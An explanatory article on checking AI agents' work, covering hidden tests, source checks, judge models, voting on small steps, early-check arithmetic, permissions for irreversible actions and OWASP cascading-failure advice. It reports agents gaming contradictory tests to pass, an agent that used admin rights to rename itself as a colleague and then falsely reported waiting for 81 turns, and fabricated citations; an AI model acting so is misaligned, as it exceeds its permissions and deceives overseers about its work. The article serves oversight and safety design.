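Passing tests is only partial evidence that a bug fix is correct. In 2025, You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu ran projects' full test suites on agents' bug fixes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, and 7.8% of the fixes failed. Nearly 30% behaved differently from the developers' own fixes, though not all of those were wrong.

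The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the tests, and preferably shouldn't see them. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, changed tests to contradict the task, so an agent could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time in one version. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing.

When an agent changes its environment, the check that takes the least effort is to read the environment's state again. Right after each change, before the agent builds on it, the harness runs a separate query and compares the result with both what the agent sent and what the task requires. The receipts in the grid experiment confirmed only what the agent sent.

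For research, the corresponding check is to open the source. In 2025, Kevin Wu and colleagues tested whether the sources that models cite for medical answers support them. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements had no support in the cited pages. The Villanova study rated a source requirement as the most direct remedy in 20 of its 95 runs, more than any other measure, mostly because a harness that stores only sourced claims would have rejected the fabrications. Someone with half an hour should start by checking the two or three numbers the conclusion depends on.

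A judge model has the widest reach in the table, but it may not use all the evidence it has access to. The judges that Rahman and colleagues tested were poor at finding the first mistake in a run, and they got worse as runs got longer. So it makes sense to give a judge a short stretch of the run, the original task, the raw tool outputs and a specific question.

Nijkamp and colleagues describe a ten-day machine-learning project that used a reviewer of this kind, a strong model with no access to the earlier conversation. The reviewer read the plan and the evidence before each expensive experiment and before each claim. In 30 reviews it produced seven critical findings. One, made before the new tasks went into use, was that an agent could satisfy the project's automatic checker without solving the task. Nobody knows how many problems the reviewer missed, since the project had no comparison.

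Repeating the run helps if attempts at the same task differ and there is a way to pick out the good one. On bioinformatics tasks, Scout's choices raised success only from 50.1% to 53.2%, a much smaller gain than on terminal tasks. Repeats can also reveal errors, because if two runs reach different totals, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right, since runs of the same task often fail together.

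Human review was never the most direct remedy in the Villanova data, and people are not very good at spotting errors in polished work. They are better at deciding what the agent should be trying to do and which risks are acceptable. In the ten-day project, a person checked in once a day and the agent referred 25 questions to them, a manageable two or three a day. Nine decisions that the project had reserved for the person also came up.

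### The value of checking early

If each step succeeds with probability p = 0.99, a 100-step run succeeds 37% of the time. Suppose the harness splits the run into ten blocks of ten steps, checks each block, and redoes any that fail. A block is good with probability g = 0.99^10, or 90.4%. If the check never rejects good work but misses a share m of bad blocks, an accepted block is good with probability g / (g + m(1 − g)). The run is right if all ten accepted blocks are good.

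The table compares this arrangement with a single check at the end, where a failed check means redoing the whole run. Brackets show the average number of steps, including repeated work.

| Bad work the check misses | 100 steps, checked at the end | 100 steps, checked every 10 | 500 steps, checked at the end | 500 steps, checked every 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% (273) | 100% (111) | 100% (76,000) | 100% (553) |
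| One fifth | 74% (203) | 81% (108) | 3% (2,400) | 35% (541) |
| Four fifths | 42% (115) | 44% (102) | 0.8% (620) | 1.7% (510) |

In a 100-step run, the quality of the check matters more than its position, and a check that misses four fifths of bad work is barely better than none. In a 500-step run, position also matters a great deal. Even a perfect check at the end is useless in practice, because the agent would need about 150 full attempts to produce one good run.

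The calculation assumes that each redo starts from a clean copy of the files and the history and has the same chance of success as before. Some blocks are beyond the agent, and retrying them does harm. If every attempt at a block is wrong and the check misses a fifth of bad work, the chance of accepting a wrong version within three attempts is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The harness should stop after two or three failures and ask for help.

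False alarms matter as well. On the software engineering runs in TRAVERSE, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failures, but the published scores imply that it also rejected more than half of the successful runs. Running a check with those rates after every ten steps would raise the success rate over 100 steps from 37% to about 66%, but the agent would take about 2.4 times as many steps. Rates measured on whole runs may not hold for short blocks, so operators should measure missed failures and false alarms on their own tasks.

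The more work a check takes, the longer the block of steps before it should be. Suppose each step is correct with probability p, a perfect check takes as much work as c steps, and a block that fails is rerun. Completing a correct block of L steps then takes the work of (L + c)/p^L steps on average. Dividing by L and minimizing gives L(L + c) = c/(−ln p). With p = 0.99, the most efficient block is about 10 steps if the check takes as much work as one step, 27 if it takes as much as ten, and 62 if it takes as much as a hundred. So a quick database query belongs after every few steps, while a person's review belongs at a handful of points in the run.

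Those points needn't be evenly spaced. The plan is worth checking before any work starts, because redoing a block won't fix a fault in the plan. Checks are also useful just before a long computation, a handover to another agent or an action that can't be undone. Nijkamp and colleagues also had the agent write down, before each experiment, what would count as success and when to stop. That gave the later check a fixed standard, although the reviewer still had to correct one stopping rule that would have compared a result with a temporary dip.

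### Voting on small steps

When no outside check is available, a system can attempt the same step several times and compare the answers. MAKER, described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), does this at every step, sampling answers until one has k more votes than any other.

Suppose each vote is right with probability p and otherwise goes to a single wrong answer, which is the worst case because scattered errors would split the opposing vote. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k)(1 − p)^w. Reversing every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^w(1 − p)^(w+k). The winning sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its reverse, whatever w is. Since every sequence can be paired like this, the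 chance that the vote picks the right answer is

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With p = 0.99 and k = 2, the vote is wrong about once in 9,800 steps, and 1,000 steps all succeed about 90% of the time, compared with 0.004% without voting. Each step takes only 2.04 votes on average, because the first two votes usually agree. Increasing k by one reduces the error rate another 99-fold, so the required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

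Meyerson and colleagues tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering. Each call gave the model the general strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returned one move and the new position. With k = 3, the system made every move correctly. If one vote in 1,000 is wrong, the formula gives about a 35% chance of a perfect run with k = 2 and 99.9% with k = 3.

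The result is impressive, but the conditions are strict. The task has to split into steps small enough that the right answer is the most likely one at each step. Here the prompt already contained the strategy, and a short program can solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge both points, since they wanted to test execution rather than insight. The answers also have to be comparable, and two good paragraphs of a report will almost never match word for word.

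The compute needed for voting rises quickly with the number of steps in each block, because whole sequences have to match. At p = 0.99 and the same k, voting on blocks of 500 steps takes about 150 times as much compute per step as voting on single steps.

The errors also have to be independent. If something about one step in 1,000 leads every voter to the same wrong answer, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is at most 0.999^1000, or 37%, however large k is. Some errors in the Hanoi experiment were correlated. With independent errors, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two of the million steps. The number was much higher when the system accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers and resampling reduced it, though one step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

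Rewording the prompt between votes might also help, as Meyerson and colleagues suggest, but not if the misleading material is in the evidence. Ten copies of the heat pump researcher could all misread "480,000 heat pumps installed" as a yearly figure.

These results also don't carry over to agents that debate until they agree, because MAKER's voters never see one another's answers. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats MAKER as an example of how small steps and local cross-checks keep errors from building up, but it leaves debate out of its main model because agents' arguments can be persuasive and wrong.

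### Actions that can't be undone

The redo calculations don't apply once an agent has sent an email or paid an invoice. If a run includes 20 such actions and each is wrong 1% of the time, the chance of at least one wrong action is 18%. A check that catches four fifths of the wrong actions before they happen reduces this to about 4%. If the same check runs afterwards, the operator only learns who was affected.

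The simplest protection is to prevent the agent from taking the action. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. An account without administrator rights would have prevented the renaming, and a limit on steps without progress would have ended the wait.

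Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes how an agent with overly broad permissions can work as designed and still do things a person would be unlikely to approve. O'Reilly's *Beyond Prompt Injection* recommends checking every proposed action against a fixed rule outside the model before it runs, regardless of the agent's reason for proposing it. The article is mainly about attacks, but a rule such as "never delete anything outside this folder" works just as well against the agent's own mistakes.

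Narrow permissions also make human approval more practical. In 2025, Anthropic reported that confining its coding agent, Claude Code, to approved folders and network addresses reduced permission requests by 84% in its own use. A person is more likely to read each request properly when there are five a day than when there are 300.

The person approving an action also needs to see what it will do. "Clean up old records" sounds harmless even when the command would delete 40,000 records, so the person should see a preview that lists them. The harness should generate the preview from the actual command, because the agent's description may contain the mistake. If possible, the agent should finish all the reversible work first and save emails as drafts and payments as a list, so that a person can approve them together after the other checks.

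Backups make some otherwise permanent actions reversible, provided the agent can't delete the backups. They can't reverse a payment, and restoring an agent to an earlier state can make it pay twice, since it may have no record of the first payment. Payment services often prevent duplicates by giving each request a key and ignoring repeats. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent rewrites its request on each attempt, so a key based on the wording may not match. The harness could base the key on the invoice number instead.

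### What OWASP advises on cascading failures

OWASP (2025), a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, drew on more than 100 experts for its list of the ten most critical risks in AI agents. Cascading failures, whether caused by attacks or accidents, are number eight. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck by a co-leader of the list, gives the example of a security agent that mistakes ordinary network traffic for an attack. Other agents trust the alert and start shutting systems down, which causes an outage.

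Velida, in *Preventing Cascading Failures in AI Agents*, quotes OWASP's ten guidelines for this risk. Most of them limit how far a mistake can travel:

- Assume that the model, the tools and outside services will sometimes fail, and isolate agents so that one failure doesn't spread.
- Give each run short-lived permissions for its own task, and check every high-impact action against a written rule first.
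- Keep planning separate from execution, with an independent set of rules between them.
- Put a checkpoint or a human review before high-risk output goes to another system.
- Set quotas and automatic cutoffs, and slow or pause the agents when activity looks abnormal.

The remaining guidelines cover gradual changes in behavior, tamper-evident logs and rehearsal. Before giving agents more freedom, an operator should replay their recorded actions from the last week in an isolated copy of the system to see whether they set off a cascade.

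Without the cutoffs, retries can multiply. If an agent tries a task three times, each attempt calls a tool three times, and each call contacts a broken database three times, the database receives 27 requests. Velida adds that retries are unusually expensive for agents because each one sends the conversation to the model again. In the false-alarm example, an hourly quota on how many machines the agents may disconnect would limit the outage even if every agent treated the alert as real.

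OWASP's list also introduces the principle of "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as giving agents only "the minimum autonomy required to perform safe, bounded tasks". This goes further than limiting permissions, since an agent with access to the payment system may still have to ask before each payment.

All this is expert advice, and OWASP doesn't report how much each measure reduces failures. But quotas and narrow permissions don't depend on a model detecting a problem, which is a good reason to set them up before adding another judge.

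### When checking costs as much as the work

Careful checking can use up the time an agent saves. If a person needs ten hours to write a market report and nine to verify one properly, the agent saves them an hour at most. If they skip the verification, they may be worse off than before, because they have a report they can't trust.

That objection is right for some work, and there the agent is more useful for parts of the job, such as finding documents. But the objection assumes that somebody has to check everything to the same standard, which often isn't necessary.

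Suppose a check costs €100 and catches 80% of wrong results. If 20% of results are wrong, the check pays for itself when a wrong result costs more than €100/(0.2 × 0.8), or €625. If a better agent is wrong only 2% of the time, the threshold rises to €6,250. So as an agent improves, it makes sense to check its work less often where mistakes cost little, but still check every time where they are expensive. The ten-day project similarly assigned work to its strongest models based on how much harm a mistake would do, not the size of the task, and 86% of its spending on worker agents went to the cheaper ones.

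Sampling also saves time when a run produces many similar items. If a person checks 60 random entries out of 500 and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% are wrong. That may be enough for tagging photographs, but it doesn't help with a report whose conclusion depends on one number.

The operator can also have the agent help prepare a check. Finding the right passage in a 200-page filing may take an hour, but confirming that a quoted passage is on page 143 takes a minute. The check is quick because the reviewer has to trust only the filing, not the agent's search. This check won't reveal relevant passages that the agent left out, so the reviewer should spend some of the saved time looking for those.

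### What to leave unsupervised

The table gives a starting point. A run is "short" if the operator has tested runs of that length on similar work and found the success rate acceptable. Any longer run is "long", even if the agent has an impressive published time horizon.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Short, reversible | Run unsupervised, with an automatic check at the end | Run unsupervised, but treat the result as a draft |
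| Long, reversible | Run unsupervised, with a check and a snapshot after each block | Split it up, and have a person review the plan and the main findings |
| Short, irreversible | Prepare unsupervised, then check before acting. Skip approval only if the possible loss is small | Have a person approve each action, with the evidence in view |
| Long, irreversible | Do the reversible part unsupervised and collect the actions for approval | Use the agent for research and drafts only |

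Suppose a company receives 500 supplier invoices a month and wants an agent to read them, match them to orders, enter them in the accounts and pay them. The numbers here are invented. Each invoice takes eight steps, and the agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time. If it processed all the invoices in a single run of 4,000 steps, it would get every step right only 1.8% of the time.

But one invoice doesn't depend on another, so the harness can start each one with an empty context. That turns the job into 500 short runs, of which about four a month go wrong. A program then compares every entry with the order and the delivery note. If it catches three of the four, one wrong entry a month remains. The company can correct an entry later, so the agent can do this part unsupervised, with a nightly backup.

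Payments need a stricter rule. The harness pays automatically only if the invoice, the order and the delivery note agree, the amount is under €500, and the supplier's bank details haven't changed. If an average of one wrong entry a month gets past the check, losses from automatic payments average at most about €500 a month. If 300 of the month's 500 invoices meet these conditions, an accountant reviews the other 200 in a list that shows each invoice next to its order. At a minute each, that takes 3 hours and 20 minutes a month, compared with nearly 42 hours to process all 500 by hand at five minutes each.

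The same company might ask the agent whether to switch to a cheaper supplier. This is a single run of perhaps 300 steps, with no test for the right answer, but nothing permanent happens until somebody signs a contract. The agent can work on it overnight after a manager has approved the plan. Before signing, the manager should open the sources for the prices and delivery times that the recommendation depends on, and call the new supplier to confirm those figures.
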